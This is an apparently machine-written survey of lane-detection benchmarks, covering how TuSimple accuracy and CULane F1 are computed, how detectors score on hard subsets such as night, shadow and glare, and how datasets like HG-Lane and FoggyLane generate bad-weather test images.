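# Lane Detection Under Natural Road Conditions and Visual Illusions: The Benchmarks and Their Relation to Adversarial Robustness

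## What lane detectors do, how they are scored, and three ways a road image can mislead them

A lane detector is a model that takes an image from a camera facing the road ahead and outputs the positions of the lane lines. Since about 2017, the leading detectors have been deep neural networks trained on thousands of road images with the lines already marked. Driver-assistance systems use lane detection to steer a car within its lane, and mapmakers use it to draw detailed road maps.

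Judging by reported scores, lane detection is close to solved on clear highways in daylight. Darkness, rain and worn paint make it harder, and so do harmless things that look like a lane line, such as a tire mark or the shadow of a railing. Several research groups have built benchmarks for these conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test images plus a rule for scoring the answers. The choice of rule matters because the same mistake can lower a detector's score a lot under one rule and not at all under another.

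### From camera image to steering

The survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains why a detector must output each lane line as a separate object, either an ordered list of points or a curve equation, rather than only marking which pixels are paint. The planning software needs the separate lines to compute the lane's centerline. The detector locates the lines in the image, so a further step projects them onto the ground using the camera's known position and optics. This projection usually assumes a flat road, so on a hill even perfectly detected lines can be projected to the wrong place.

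Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers the car using the detected lane lines, while the driver stays alert and ready to take over. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes the typical system as three modules: lane detection, lateral control (which plans a path and a steering angle) and vehicle actuation (which turns the wheel). In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) connected several detectors to the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Their simulated car follows the path halfway between the left and right lines.

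If a detector in a 3.6-meter-wide lane mistakes a tire mark one meter to the left of the right-hand line for the line itself, the path halfway between the detected lines moves half a meter to the left, and the car moves with it. By Sato and Chen's figures, a car in the middle of such a lane touches the line after drifting 0.735 meters, so this one error uses up about two thirds of that distance.

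### Five families of detector

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts lane detectors into five families, which differ in how the network represents a line.

Segmentation detectors label every pixel as lane line or background. The best known is SCNN, introduced in *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017), which passes information along the rows and columns of the image so that it can continue a line hidden behind a car. To turn the pixel map into lines, SCNN takes the most likely position on every twentieth row and joins these positions with a smooth curve. Labeling every pixel takes time, and *PoseDriver* (2026) reports that SCNN processes only 7.5 images per second.

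Keypoint detectors find individual points on the lines and then group the points that belong together. According to *GFSR* (2026), they still depend on the quality of that grouping.

Anchor detectors start from a set of candidate lines, which are usually straight. For each candidate, the network predicts how likely it is to be a real lane line and how far to shift it sideways at each height in the image. LaneATT, the detector in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), works this way.

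Row-wise classification detectors lay a coarse grid over the image and pick one cell in every row for each lane line. They are fast. Sato and Chen cite more than 300 images per second for UltraFast, a row-wise detector, against 75 for a segmentation detector of similar accuracy. The method suits lines that extend ahead of the car but works poorly on lines that run nearly sideways across the image, because several cells in one row then belong to the same line.

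Curve-fitting detectors output the coefficients of an equation. *PolyLaneNet* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) uses a third-degree polynomial by default, so four coefficients determine the shape of a line. Honda and Uchida (2023), in *CLRerNet*, point out a drawback: an error in one coefficient changes the shape of the whole line.

The borders between the families are partly convention. Honda and Uchida group anchor detectors with row-wise detectors because both produce one horizontal position per row, while Sato and Chen separate the two and leave out keypoint detectors. Without test results, we can only guess from the designs how each family will fail, for example that a keypoint detector will produce a few stray points or that a curve detector will bend the whole curve.

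### TuSimple accuracy

The older of the two common scoring rules comes from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, a competition whose dataset has 6,408 images of US highways, each 1280 by 720 pixels. The true lines consist of points at fixed heights, ten pixels apart. A detector's point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true point at the same height, measured sideways. Then:

accuracy = correct points / all true points

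A line counts as found when at least 85% of its points are correct. Tabelini and colleagues compute accuracy for each image and then average across images, so an image with two lines has the same weight as one with five.

The rule is lenient. A detected line that runs 19 pixels to the side of the true one along its whole length gets full marks. If a line has 40 true points, a detector can put six of them anywhere and still be credited with finding the line, even if those six are the points nearest the car. Tabelini and colleagues call the rule too permissive of local errors. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* describes TuSimple results as already saturated in 2020 and suggests that simple scenes and a permissive rule are the likely reasons.

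Accuracy is an even worse measure of how detectors handle deceptive road features. The formula counts only points on true lines, so a false line doesn't lower the score. *Eigenlanes* (2022) reports accuracies of 95.82% for UltraFast and 96.82% for the segmentation detector RESA, but 19% of the lines UltraFast predicted were false, compared with under 4% for RESA. Researchers therefore usually also report the false positive rate (false lines divided by predicted lines) and the false negative rate (missed lines divided by true lines). The false positive rate is the first number to check when testing whether a detector mistakes tire marks for lane lines.

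### CULane F1

Pan and colleagues published the other common rule together with CULane, a dataset of 133,235 images from drives in and around Beijing, each 1640 by 590 pixels. Their scoring program draws every true and every predicted line as a strip 30 pixels wide. It then computes the intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted and a true strip, meaning the area where they overlap divided by the area that they cover together. A predicted line is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a true line is above 0.5. Pan and colleagues also report a loose version with a threshold of 0.3. (He and colleagues give CULane's threshold as 75%, which is either a slip or a stricter variant.)

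Every predicted line without a match is a false positive (FP), and every true line without a match is a false negative (FN). From these counts follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In OpenMMLab's widely available implementation, *Source code for mmdet.evaluation.metrics.culane_metric*, each predicted line can match at most one true line, and the program adds up the counts over all images before it computes a single F1.

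If a road has four true lines and a detector predicts four, three of which match, there are three true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the detector also reports a tire mark as a fifth line, recall stays at 0.75, but precision falls to 0.6 and F1 to 0.67. TuSimple accuracy would stay the same. For example, if the three matched lines were perfect, the fourth prediction had 60% of its points right, and all four lines had equally many points, accuracy would be 90% with or without the tire mark.

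On CULane's images of curves, the detector *E2E ERFNet* matched 707 lines, predicted 438 false ones and missed 605, according to a log published with it. This gives a precision of 0.617, a recall of 0.539 and an F1 of 0.575. CULane has no true lines in its images of crossroads, so F1 is useless there and the number of false lines is used instead.

Two upright strips, each 30 pixels wide and offset sideways by d pixels, have an IoU of (30 − d) / (30 + d). The IoU stays above 0.5 when d is under 10 pixels, and above 0.3 when d is under about 16. A tilted strip is wider when measured sideways, so a line at 45 degrees can be off by about 14 pixels and still pass at 0.5. Honda and Uchida designed their detector's training around this effect. The IoU rule and TuSimple accuracy both depend on sideways distance, and Sato and Chen call them almost equivalent, but 10 pixels is 0.6% of the width of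 a CULane image, while TuSimple's 20 pixels is 1.6% of the width of its images. Lowering the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises SCNN's F1 on CULane from 71.6% to 80.9%.

F1 also depends on the detector's confidence scores. A detector usually produces many candidate lines, gives each a confidence score, and discards those below a cutoff. Honda and Uchida took a trained detector with an F1 of 80.86% and replaced its confidence scores with the true IoU of each candidate, without moving any line. F1 rose to 98.47%. The right line was therefore nearly always among the candidates, and most of the errors came from poor confidence scores. So a low F1 at night could mean that the detector put the line in the wrong place or that it gave a correctly placed line too little confidence, and F1 alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

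Both rules treat all lines alike. Sato and Chen argue that, for steering, the two lines beside the car matter far more than the outer edge of the next lane, and near points matter more than distant ones. Two detected lines that are both off by more than 20 pixels can still keep a car in its lane if they run parallel to the real ones. After simulated drives with four detectors, Sato and Chen concluded that some gains in accuracy and F1 may not have improved driving and may even have made it worse. Four detectors are a small sample for judging a whole field, but a benchmark score is still best read as a measure of how well a detector reproduces the marked lines in an image, not of whether the car stays in its lane.

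### Absolute and relative drop

Robustness benchmarks mostly report how much a score falls. The absolute drop is the score on normal images minus the score on disturbed images, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the score on normal images. With invented numbers:

| Detector | Normal images | Disturbed images | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
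| A | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |

Detector B is more robust by absolute drop, but A is more robust by relative drop. The absolute drop favors weak detectors, which have fewer points to lose. Dividing by the normal score corrects for that, but it can make a small loss look large when the normal score is low. The score on disturbed images still matters, because A scores higher on them than B does on normal images. A paper that reports "a drop of 10%" could mean either kind of drop, so it helps to check which.

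Drops in score can mislead in two further ways. First, a drop measures the effect of a disturbance only if nothing else has changed. This holds for paired images, which show the same scene with and without the disturbance, but not for separate collections of day and night photographs, because the roads photographed at night may be harder regardless of the light. Second, disturbances are usually graded by severity from level 1 to level 5, and the same level can stand for different strengths. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 and found that the levels did not correspond. Levels are even less likely to match between different disturbances, such as rain and glare.

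### Corruption, illusion and optimized marking

Becker and colleagues sort image disturbances by source as well as appearance, because disturbances that look alike can have different causes and behave differently. The same approach works for roads, where the main distinctions are whether a change affects most of the image or only one place in it, and whether someone chose it to cause an error.

A natural corruption affects most of the image, and nobody chose it. Darkness, fog and rain belong here. An environmental illusion is also unplanned, but it is local: a feature of the scene that hides a lane line or looks like one. Zhang and colleagues draw this line when they contrast snow, which disturbs the entire input, with shadows and tire marks, which leave most of the image intact and put a misleading pattern in one spot. An optimized marking is local too, but someone computed its appearance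 or position to make a lane detector fail. (The remaining combination, a deliberate change to the whole image, requires tampering with the camera's data. Nobody can paint it on a road.)

The errors should differ as well. Fog lowers contrast, so the detector should mostly miss lines, reducing recall. A tire mark resembles a lane line, so the detector should mostly report lines that aren't there, reducing precision. This is only a tendency, since a parked van that covers a lane line is local, like a tire mark, but lowers recall.

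The first question doesn't always have a clear answer. Low sun can leave one bright streak on wet asphalt or wash out the whole picture, and for some images between these extremes the label is arbitrary. The second question is harder, and three examples test it.

Zhang and colleagues found that sunlight falling through a railing onto the road can, at certain sun angles, form bright stripes that closely resemble lane lines in both shape and color. Such a stripe is an illusion because it is local and nobody planned it. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes sunlit stripes made on purpose, with a search algorithm used to find shapes that detectors would take for lane lines. Those stripes are optimized markings, although a photograph of one could look just like a photograph of an accidental stripe, and no detector can tell from a single image how a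 stripe came about. Because the search keeps the worst case out of many, a detector could handle nearly every accidental stripe and still fail on the optimized ones.

"Natural" here means without an attacker, so it can include man-made features. For example, road crews seal cracks to keep water out, and some of those cracks run parallel to the lane. Because nobody meant the sealed cracks to mislead a detector, they count as illusions, so Zhang and colleagues include line-like road repairs in their benchmark.

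A plain line painted by a prankster is the hardest case to classify. It is not an environmental illusion, because the prankster wants to cause an error, and it is not an optimized marking, because the prankster placed it by eye rather than computing its position. A human driver might well follow it, which is less likely with most optimized markings. In 2021, Sato and Chen tested a related case, a drawn line whose endpoints and width came from a search, which does count as optimized. The prankster's line is most useful as a comparison. If a line painted by eye fools a detector as often as a computed one does, the computation added nothing, and the detector's weakness is simply that it accepts painted lines as lane markings.

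## CULane's hard subsets: night, shadow, dazzling light and missing lines

When Pan and colleagues introduced CULane in 2017, the public datasets for lane detection were small or easy. Caltech Lanes had 1,224 images, and TuSimple showed light traffic and clear lane markings. CULane added darkness, shadow, glare and heavy traffic, with a separate F1 score for each. Papers on new lane detectors still report these scores in 2026.

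### Six cars in Beijing

Pan and colleagues mounted cameras on six cars with different drivers and recorded more than 55 hours of video in Beijing on different days. They extracted 133,235 frames of city streets, country roads and highways, corrected the lens distortion, and split the frames into 88,880 for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. The names of the download folders suggest that the test images come from three of the drivers and the rest from the other three. If so, detectors are tested on drives that weren't in the training data, but in the same city.

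The test set has one normal category and eight hard ones. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the share of each category except dazzling light. The listed shares add up to 98.6%, which leaves 1.4% for dazzling light.

| Category | Share of test images | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 9,610 |
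| Crowded | 23.4% | 8,120 |
| Night | 20.3% | 7,040 |
| No line | 11.7% | 4,060 |
| Crossroad | 9.0% | 3,120 |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 940 |
| Arrow | 2.6% | 900 |
| Dazzling light | 1.4% | 490 |
| Curve | 1.2% | 420 |

The hard categories together make up 72.3% of the test set but vary widely in size. Normal, crowded and night images largely determine the total F1. A detector that found no lanes in dazzling light would lose only about one point of total F1.

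### Labels for lines that nobody can see

The annotators drew each lane line by hand as a cubic spline, a smooth curve through a few chosen points. Where a car covered a line or the paint had worn away, they judged its position from context and drew it anyway. Pan and colleagues argued that people infer such lines easily and that a driving system needs them too. The annotators labeled at most four lines per image, and none on the far side of a barrier. A fifth line that a detector correctly finds therefore counts as a false positive.

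*Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (2020), which introduced the UltraFast detector, calls hidden lines the "no-visual-clue" problem. When a car hides a line, a detector can still infer the line's position from the other lines, the shape of the road and even the direction of the car. UltraFast therefore uses features from the whole image to pick the line's position in each row. During training, two extra penalties push it toward lines that are continuous and nearly straight. This suits CULane, whose labels include hidden lines. It also trains the detector to report lines where no paint is visible, which could make the detector easier to mislead, though CULane can't show whether it does.

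The annotators drew no lane lines at crossroads, so recall there is zero divided by zero, and papers give the number of false lines instead of an F1. Zou (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Multi-Model Lane Detection Methods*, ran the scoring program on three detectors and got an F1 of 0 and a recall of −1 at crossroads for each. The reported count for SCNN is 1,990 false lines, about two for every three images. False lines at crossroads also lower the total F1.

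The crossroad counts vary widely. Lv, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Siamese Transformer with Hierarchical Refinement for Lane Detection*, list detectors with 19 to 2,688 false lines, and *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* gives 7,013 for a detector called FastDraw. A detector that never reports a line would get the best possible count, zero, so the count means little without the F1 from other categories. Laneformer, the detector with 19 false lines, has an F1 of 91.77 on normal images, about the same as LaneATT's, so it isn't simply failing to report lines. Apart from Laneformer's smaller versions, every other detector in Lv and colleagues' list has at least 1,000 false lines.

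### The scores of 2017 and 2020

SCNN, Pan and colleagues' own detector, reached a total F1 of 71.6 in 2017. It scored 90.6 on normal images, 66.1 at night, 66.9 in shadow, 58.5 in dazzling light and 43.4 where no line was visible. A detector built on ResNet-101, a general-purpose image network, came second with a total of 70.8. It trailed SCNN in most categories but scored higher in dazzling light (59.8 against 58.5) and on curves (65.5 against 64.4). Which detector is better therefore depends on the subset, if such small differences are real.

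The test set's roughly 420 curve images have at most four labeled lines each, or about 1,700 in total. If each line were an independent trial, a recall near 60% would have a standard error of at least 1.2 points, which is more than ResNet-101's lead on curves. This estimate is rough. Both detectors were tested on the same images, which cancels some of the noise in the comparison, but frames from the same video resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size.

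UltraFast and LaneATT followed in 2020. Each comes in several versions with different backbones, the general image networks that extract features for the lane-specific part. The SCNN scores in the table come from Pan and colleagues, and the others come from the UltraFast and LaneATT papers. "R34" stands for a ResNet backbone with 34 layers.

| Category | SCNN | UltraFast R18 | UltraFast R34 | LaneATT R18 | LaneATT R34 | LaneATT R122 |
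|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 91.11 | 92.14 | 91.74 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 72.96 | 75.03 | 76.16 |
| Night | 66.1 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.95 | 70.72 | 70.81 |
| No line | 43.4 | 40.2 | 44.4 | 48.35 | 49.39 | 50.46 |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 70.91 | 78.15 | 76.31 |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.49 | 88.38 | 86.29 |
| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 65.72 | 66.47 | 69.47 |
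| Curve | 64.4 | 57.9 | 69.5 | 63.37 | 67.72 | 64.05 |
| Crossroad (false lines) | 1,990 | 1,743 | 2,037 | 1,170 | 1,330 | 1,264 |
| Total | 71.6 | 68.4 | 72.3 | 75.09 | 76.68 | 77.02 |

The ranking changes with the subset here too. UltraFast R34 beats every version of LaneATT on curves, although its total score is 2.8 to 4.7 points lower. This may be partly because LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines. The largest version of LaneATT has the best total score but does worse than LaneATT R34 in shadow and on curves.

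Detectors with equal F1 scores can also make different errors. Zou reports precision and recall for each category. At night, SCNN and PINet, a keypoint detector, both have an F1 of about 66. SCNN's precision is 65.9% and its recall is 65.3%, so about a third of the lines it reports are wrong and it misses about a third of the true ones. PINet's precision is 83.0% and its recall is 54.8%, so it misses nearly half of the true lines but is usually right when it reports one. The two detectors are not equally safe, because a driver-assistance system could respond to a missing line by handing control back to the driver, but a false line might cause it to steer the car the wrong way.

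Where no line is visible, PINet's recall falls to 35.2% with 74.0% precision, and LaneATT's recall falls to 39.4% with 66.1% precision. Most of their errors in this category are lines they failed to detect.

### Which subsets have improved since

The best recent detectors score about ten points higher than SCNN overall. *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025) starts from random candidate lines and trains a network to move them step by step onto the real ones. *GFSR* (May 2026) trains a detector to predict how well each candidate fits the true line and uses this prediction when selecting which candidates to keep. The next table compares their best versions with SCNN and CLRNet, an anchor detector from 2022. The last column shows how much of SCNN's shortfall (100 minus its F1) GFSR has removed.

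| Category | SCNN (2017) | CLRNet (2022) | DiffusionLane (2025) | GFSR (2026) | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 93.73 | 94.15 | 94.27 | 39% |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 79.59 | 79.99 | 80.22 | 35% |
| Night | 66.1 | 75.37 | 76.87 | 76.55 | 31% |
| No line | 43.4 | 54.58 | 56.45 | 55.39 | 21% |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 82.51 | 83.80 | 83.53 | 50% |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 90.62 | 90.41 | 90.50 | 40% |
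| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 75.30 | 74.57 | 75.99 | 42% |
| Curve | 64.4 | 74.13 | 75.02 | 77.71 | 37% |
| Crossroad (false lines) | 1,990 | 1,155 | 1,133 | 880 | 56% fewer |
| Total | 71.6 | 80.47 | 81.32 | 81.46 | 35% |

Shadow has improved most relative to its shortfall, half of which is gone. Dazzling light gained more points, 17.5, but started lower. Images without a visible line lag far behind all other categories, and night has also improved less than average. Most of the progress came before 2023. Between CLRNet and GFSR, which use the same backbone here, only curves gained more than 1.2 points.

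The improvement looks larger when the IoU threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which means an upright line can be off by only about 4 pixels instead of 10. At 0.75, SCNN's total F1 is 39.84 and GFSR's is 65.01, a gain of 25 points. Newer detectors therefore place lines much more precisely, which the usual score at 0.5 only partly reflects.

No detector leads in every category. *GFSR* gives a total of 81.12 for CLRerNet, Honda and Uchida's detector, but *PoseDriver* lists it at 81.43, presumably from a different training run. That version scores 57.31 where no line is visible, 76.92 at night and 84.35 in shadow, all higher than GFSR. In dazzling light, a curve-fitting detector called BSNet leads Zhou and Shao's comparison with 76.65, although its total is only 79.89. Recent gains can be very small. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection*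 (2026) reports total improvements of 0.14 points for one existing detector and 0.17 for another.

### What a low subset score proves

SCNN scored 24.5 points lower at night than on normal images, but the gap may not be due to darkness alone. The night images show different streets and traffic, and the normal category contains only what was left after Pan and colleagues had moved the crowded, worn and shadowed scenes to other categories. If SCNN would score 78 on the night streets in daylight, for example, darkness would account for about 12 points of the gap, and the streets and traffic would account for the rest. CULane has no paired day and night images with which to measure the two effects separately.

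Results from a second dataset suggest that a night score depends heavily on the choice of streets and labels, so it is weak evidence of how well a detector works at night in general. Lv and colleagues tested their detector on both CULane and OpenLane, another large collection of real road images, using the same kind of F1 score. Their largest version scored 75.81 on CULane's night images, 5 points below its overall score. On OpenLane's night images it scored 52.2, which is 17.5 points below its overall score there. The two datasets differ in their roads and also in the task, since OpenLane's labels cover 14 kinds of line, including curbs.

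The categories also have no severity levels, so an F1 of 76 at night could mean fairly good results everywhere, or nearly perfect results under street lamps and failure on unlit roads. The shadow category doesn't separate natural corruptions, such as a bridge that darkens the whole road, from illusions, such as the stripes cast by a railing.

CULane's training images also come from the same city as its test images and include the same conditions, so a subset score measures how well a detector handles familiar difficulties. Zhou and Shao's results on Carlane, a dataset for adapting detectors from simulated to real images, show how poorly a detector can perform without such training. When CLRerNet, which is among the best detectors on CULane, was trained only on Carlane's simulated source images, between 32% and 36% of the lines it reported on the test images were false.

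Scores in small categories are also noisy. *GFSR* reports results for six backbones whose total scores differ by at most 0.8 points. Their scores differ by 0.6 points at night, but by 4.0 in dazzling light and 3.5 on curves. Some backbones may really cope better with glare, but scores there don't consistently rise with backbone size, since ResNet-101 does worse than the smaller ResNet-50.

Retraining can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues retrained LaneATT R34 without the altered copies of images its developers had used. Its total fell only 0.9 points below the published score, but its shadow score fell from 78.15 to 73.66. Adding their own training method raised the total slightly but lowered the shadow score to 71.47, although they write that every category improved. A lead of two points in shadow or dazzling light is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

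The "no line" scores have a different problem. The annotators had to guess where an invisible line would run, and a detector's prediction has to fall within about 10 pixels of that guess. Two careful people might disagree by more than that on a wide road without markings. Without a measure of annotator agreement, nobody knows whether a perfect detector could score 95 or only 70. The category also penalizes a detector for reporting no line where no paint is visible. Because it tests guessing from context more than detecting visible paint, a low score is poor evidence that a detector has trouble with worn paint.

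### Why the scores are still useful

Although the lack of pairing makes comparisons between conditions unreliable, detectors can still be compared within a condition. Every detector is tested on the same roughly 7,040 night images, so LaneATT's lead of more than four points over SCNN can't come from easier streets. The scores don't show whether LaneATT copes better with the darkness itself or with something else in those images, such as the traffic.

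The measurements are also repeatable. When Zou ran LaneATT without retraining it, the F1 in every category came within 0.25 points of the published R34 scores. So the scoring adds almost no noise, and the large swings in small categories come from training and the detectors' designs. SCNN was less consistent, scoring 63.3 in dazzling light in Zou's run compared with 58.5 in 2017, possibly because Zou's run used a different trained copy of the network.

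CULane's other strength is that its images come from ordinary driving. Its shadows and glare are real, and they appear roughly as often as the drivers met them in Beijing. Night scenes make up a fifth of the test images, and dazzling light about one in seventy. A benchmark with the same number of images for each disturbance can measure performance in rare conditions more precisely, but it is less useful for estimating how often a weakness would matter on the road.

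CULane also allows comparison over time, because researchers have tested detectors on the same images with the same scoring rule since 2017. Shadow scores have improved, while missing-line scores have lagged. Scores copied from one paper to another need some care because they can differ. For CLRerNet with a ResNet-34 backbone, *GFSR* gives a night score of 76.53, while Zhou and Shao give 76.02. That difference is larger than many of the improvements new papers report.

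CULane has no separate category for rain, snow or fog. *HG-Lane* (2026) adds these conditions by generating bad-weather versions of CULane's normal images.

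## Rain, snow, fog and darkness: collected and generated test images

Most lane datasets, like CULane, lack bad weather. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) reviews 20 public datasets and reports that four contain real photographs of rain and four contain real photographs of fog. Only one shows snow lying on the road, and its images come from a simulator. Bad weather is rare, and it makes lane lines hard to see and label. Researchers have therefore either collected a small number of real images or changed the weather in clear images that already have labels.

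### VPGNet's rainy drives through Seoul

For *VPGNet*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017) drove through downtown Seoul for three weeks and kept one video frame per second, 21,097 in total. Of these, 13,925 show dry daytime roads, 4,059 rain, 825 heavy rain and 2,288 night. They mounted the camera behind the windshield to keep it dry, so a wiper blade appears in some heavy-rain images.

Their detector, also called VPGNet, learns to predict the vanishing point, where the parallel lines of the road meet in the distance. The idea comes from human drivers, who can follow a lane they hardly see by looking at where the road leads. For single white lines, this extra task raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.42 in heavy rain and from 0.27 to 0.42 at night, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.49 on dry roads. (This F1 counts small grid cells and also requires the right line type, so it isn't comparable with CULane's.)

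Like CULane's categories, these conditions aren't paired, so the scores are weak evidence of how much rain harms detection. On single yellow lines, for example, VPGNet scored higher in heavy rain (0.71) than in dry daylight (0.58), and the heavy-rain test set has only 363 images. Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann now list the dataset as unavailable.

### How HG-Lane changes the weather but keeps the labels

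Changing the weather in an existing photograph solves the pairing problem and makes new labels unnecessary, provided the lane lines stay exactly where they were. *HG-Lane*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, uses pretrained image generators to turn CULane's normal images into snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes in up to three steps.

1. The program builds a control map, a black-and-white outline of the scene. It draws the labeled lane lines as strips and keeps only the strip pixels that have the color of paint in the photograph, so that a dashed line stays dashed. Then it adds all the edges that the Canny algorithm, a standard edge detector, finds in the image.
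2. A diffusion model redraws the scene. Such a model produces an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Here it starts from a noisy version of the photograph. The prompt supplies the weather, and a ControlNet, an add-on network that ties a diffusion model to a given outline, holds the result to the control map. Snow, rain and fog images are finished at this point.
3. For night and dusk, a second ControlNet, built for editing existing images, changes the colors and the light.

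To test the design, Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet on images from several variants of the process. The full version gave an F1 of 88.49. Swapping the order of the two ControlNets lowered it to 62.56, because coloring the scene before fixing its outline can leave the lane lines invisible. Removing the labels from the control map and keeping only the edges lowered F1 by just 1.68 points. Leaving out the editing step lowered it to 64.01, which is puzzling because three of the five generated conditions never use that step.

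### HG-Lane's 30,000 images and the headline gains

The benchmark has 5,000 normal images from CULane and 5,000 generated images for each of the five other conditions. Zhao and colleagues use 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves 1,000 test images per condition. They trained a small version of CLRNet on three different sets: 4,000 normal images, 24,000 normal images, and 24,000 images spread evenly over the six conditions. (These counts include the validation images.)

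| Test condition | 4,000 normal | 24,000 normal | 24,000 mixed | Gain over 4,000 | Gain over 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.01 | 87.28 | 91.64 | 8.63 | 4.36 |
| Snow | 46.08 | 51.79 | 84.88 | 38.80 | 33.09 |
| Rain | 70.34 | 71.48 | 85.30 | 14.96 | 13.82 |
| Fog | 58.54 | 58.31 | 85.38 | 26.84 | 27.07 |
| Night | 70.09 | 62.67 | 91.59 | 21.50 | 28.92 |
| Dusk | 79.95 | 75.62 | 91.99 | 12.04 | 16.37 |
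| Overall F1 | 68.74 | 68.89 | 88.49 | 19.75 | 19.60 |
| Overall mF1 | 42.16 | 45.42 | 63.03 | 20.87 | 17.61 |

The last row, mF1, is the average of the F1 scores at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so precise lane placement raises it. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 20.87 points in mF1, compares training on 24,000 mixed images with training on 4,000 normal ones. Compared with training on 24,000 normal images, the gain is 17.61 points. The choice of baseline hardly affects overall F1, but it changes the order of the conditions below snow. Night gains more than fog when the number of images is equal, because the additional daytime images made CLRNet worse at night.

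Zhao and colleagues also trained and tested more than a dozen other detectors on the benchmark. FENet had the highest overall F1, 92.76. This ranking deserves little weight, because every detector started without pretrained weights and had only 12 passes through the training data, which favors networks that learn quickly. LaneATT R18 scored 81.78 on the normal images, more than nine points below its published score on CULane's normal images. The results also contain at least one error. LSTR's overall F1 is listed as 65.07, but its lowest score in any condition is 74.40, and an F1 pooled over all conditions can't be lower than the lowest of them. FENet's scores for fog (95.05) and dusk (90.43) also look swapped, since nearly every other detector does much better at dusk than in fog.

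### Comparing the image generators

Four other generators produced the same kinds of scene for comparison. Zhao and colleagues report CLRNet's F1 for each, along with two measures of realism. The first, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. The second is a rating by 20 people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Generator | CLRNet F1 | FID | Human rating |
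|---|---|---|---|
| PITI | 58.50 | 390.5 | 1.10 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69.02 | 236.7 | 2.35 |
| Flux.1 | 70.04 | 120.3 | 2.50 |
| CycleGAN | 81.49 | 99.8 | 3.75 |
| HG-Lane | 88.49 | 80.1 | 4.15 |

CycleGAN, the oldest of the serious competitors, comes closest. It learns to translate between two collections of images, such as day and night, without needing pairs of the same scene, but it must learn each kind of weather separately. HG-Lane's F1 here was measured on its own test images. If CLRNet was tested on those same images after training on the other generators' output, HG-Lane had an advantage. If it was tested on each generator's own images, the scores come from different tests. The human ratings avoid this problem and rank the five generators in the same order.

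### Fog from a formula: FoggyLane and its synthetic companions

Fog is easier to simulate than snow because it follows a simple optical law. The idea of adding fog to clear road images predates the current generators. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Foggy Lane Dataset Synthesized from Monocular Images for Lane Detection Algorithms* to enlarge training sets, since earlier collections of synthetic road fog had as few as 72 images.

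Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Real-Time Lane Detection Method with Fog-Enhanced Feature Fusion*, built on this work and made three datasets. FoggyLane consists of 1,423 real images: 1,086 from their own drives in the Chinese cities of Suzhou and Urumqi between October 2023 and January 2024, and 337 from two YouTube videos. FoggyCULane and FoggyTusimple are CULane and TuSimple with computer-generated fog. FoggyLane is distinctive because every image in it is foggy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues write that no public foggy lane dataset existed before and list BDD100K, a large American collection, as having no fog, but Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann list fog in both BDD100K and OpenLane.

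The fog formula treats each pixel as a mixture of the object's own light and the gray light of the fog:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in the clear image, and I is its brightness in fog. A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β is the fog's density. The share t of the object's light that gets through the fog shrinks as distance or density grows.

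A photograph doesn't record distances, so a neural network called S2R-DepthNet estimates d for every pixel. To find A, the program takes the darkest color value in the neighborhood of each pixel. In a clear outdoor image, these values are close to zero except in the sky and other pale areas, so the brightest 0.1% indicate the color distant haze would have. Setting β to 2, 4 or 8 gives light, medium or heavy fog.

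For paint and asphalt at the same distance, the formula multiplies their difference in brightness by t. At a distance of 0.25, the three densities leave 61%, 37% and 14% of the original contrast. The distance must be on a relative scale, because with β = 2 and d in meters, 86% of the contrast would be gone one meter from the camera. The three levels therefore don't correspond to a visibility in meters, the measure weather services and drivers would use for fog.

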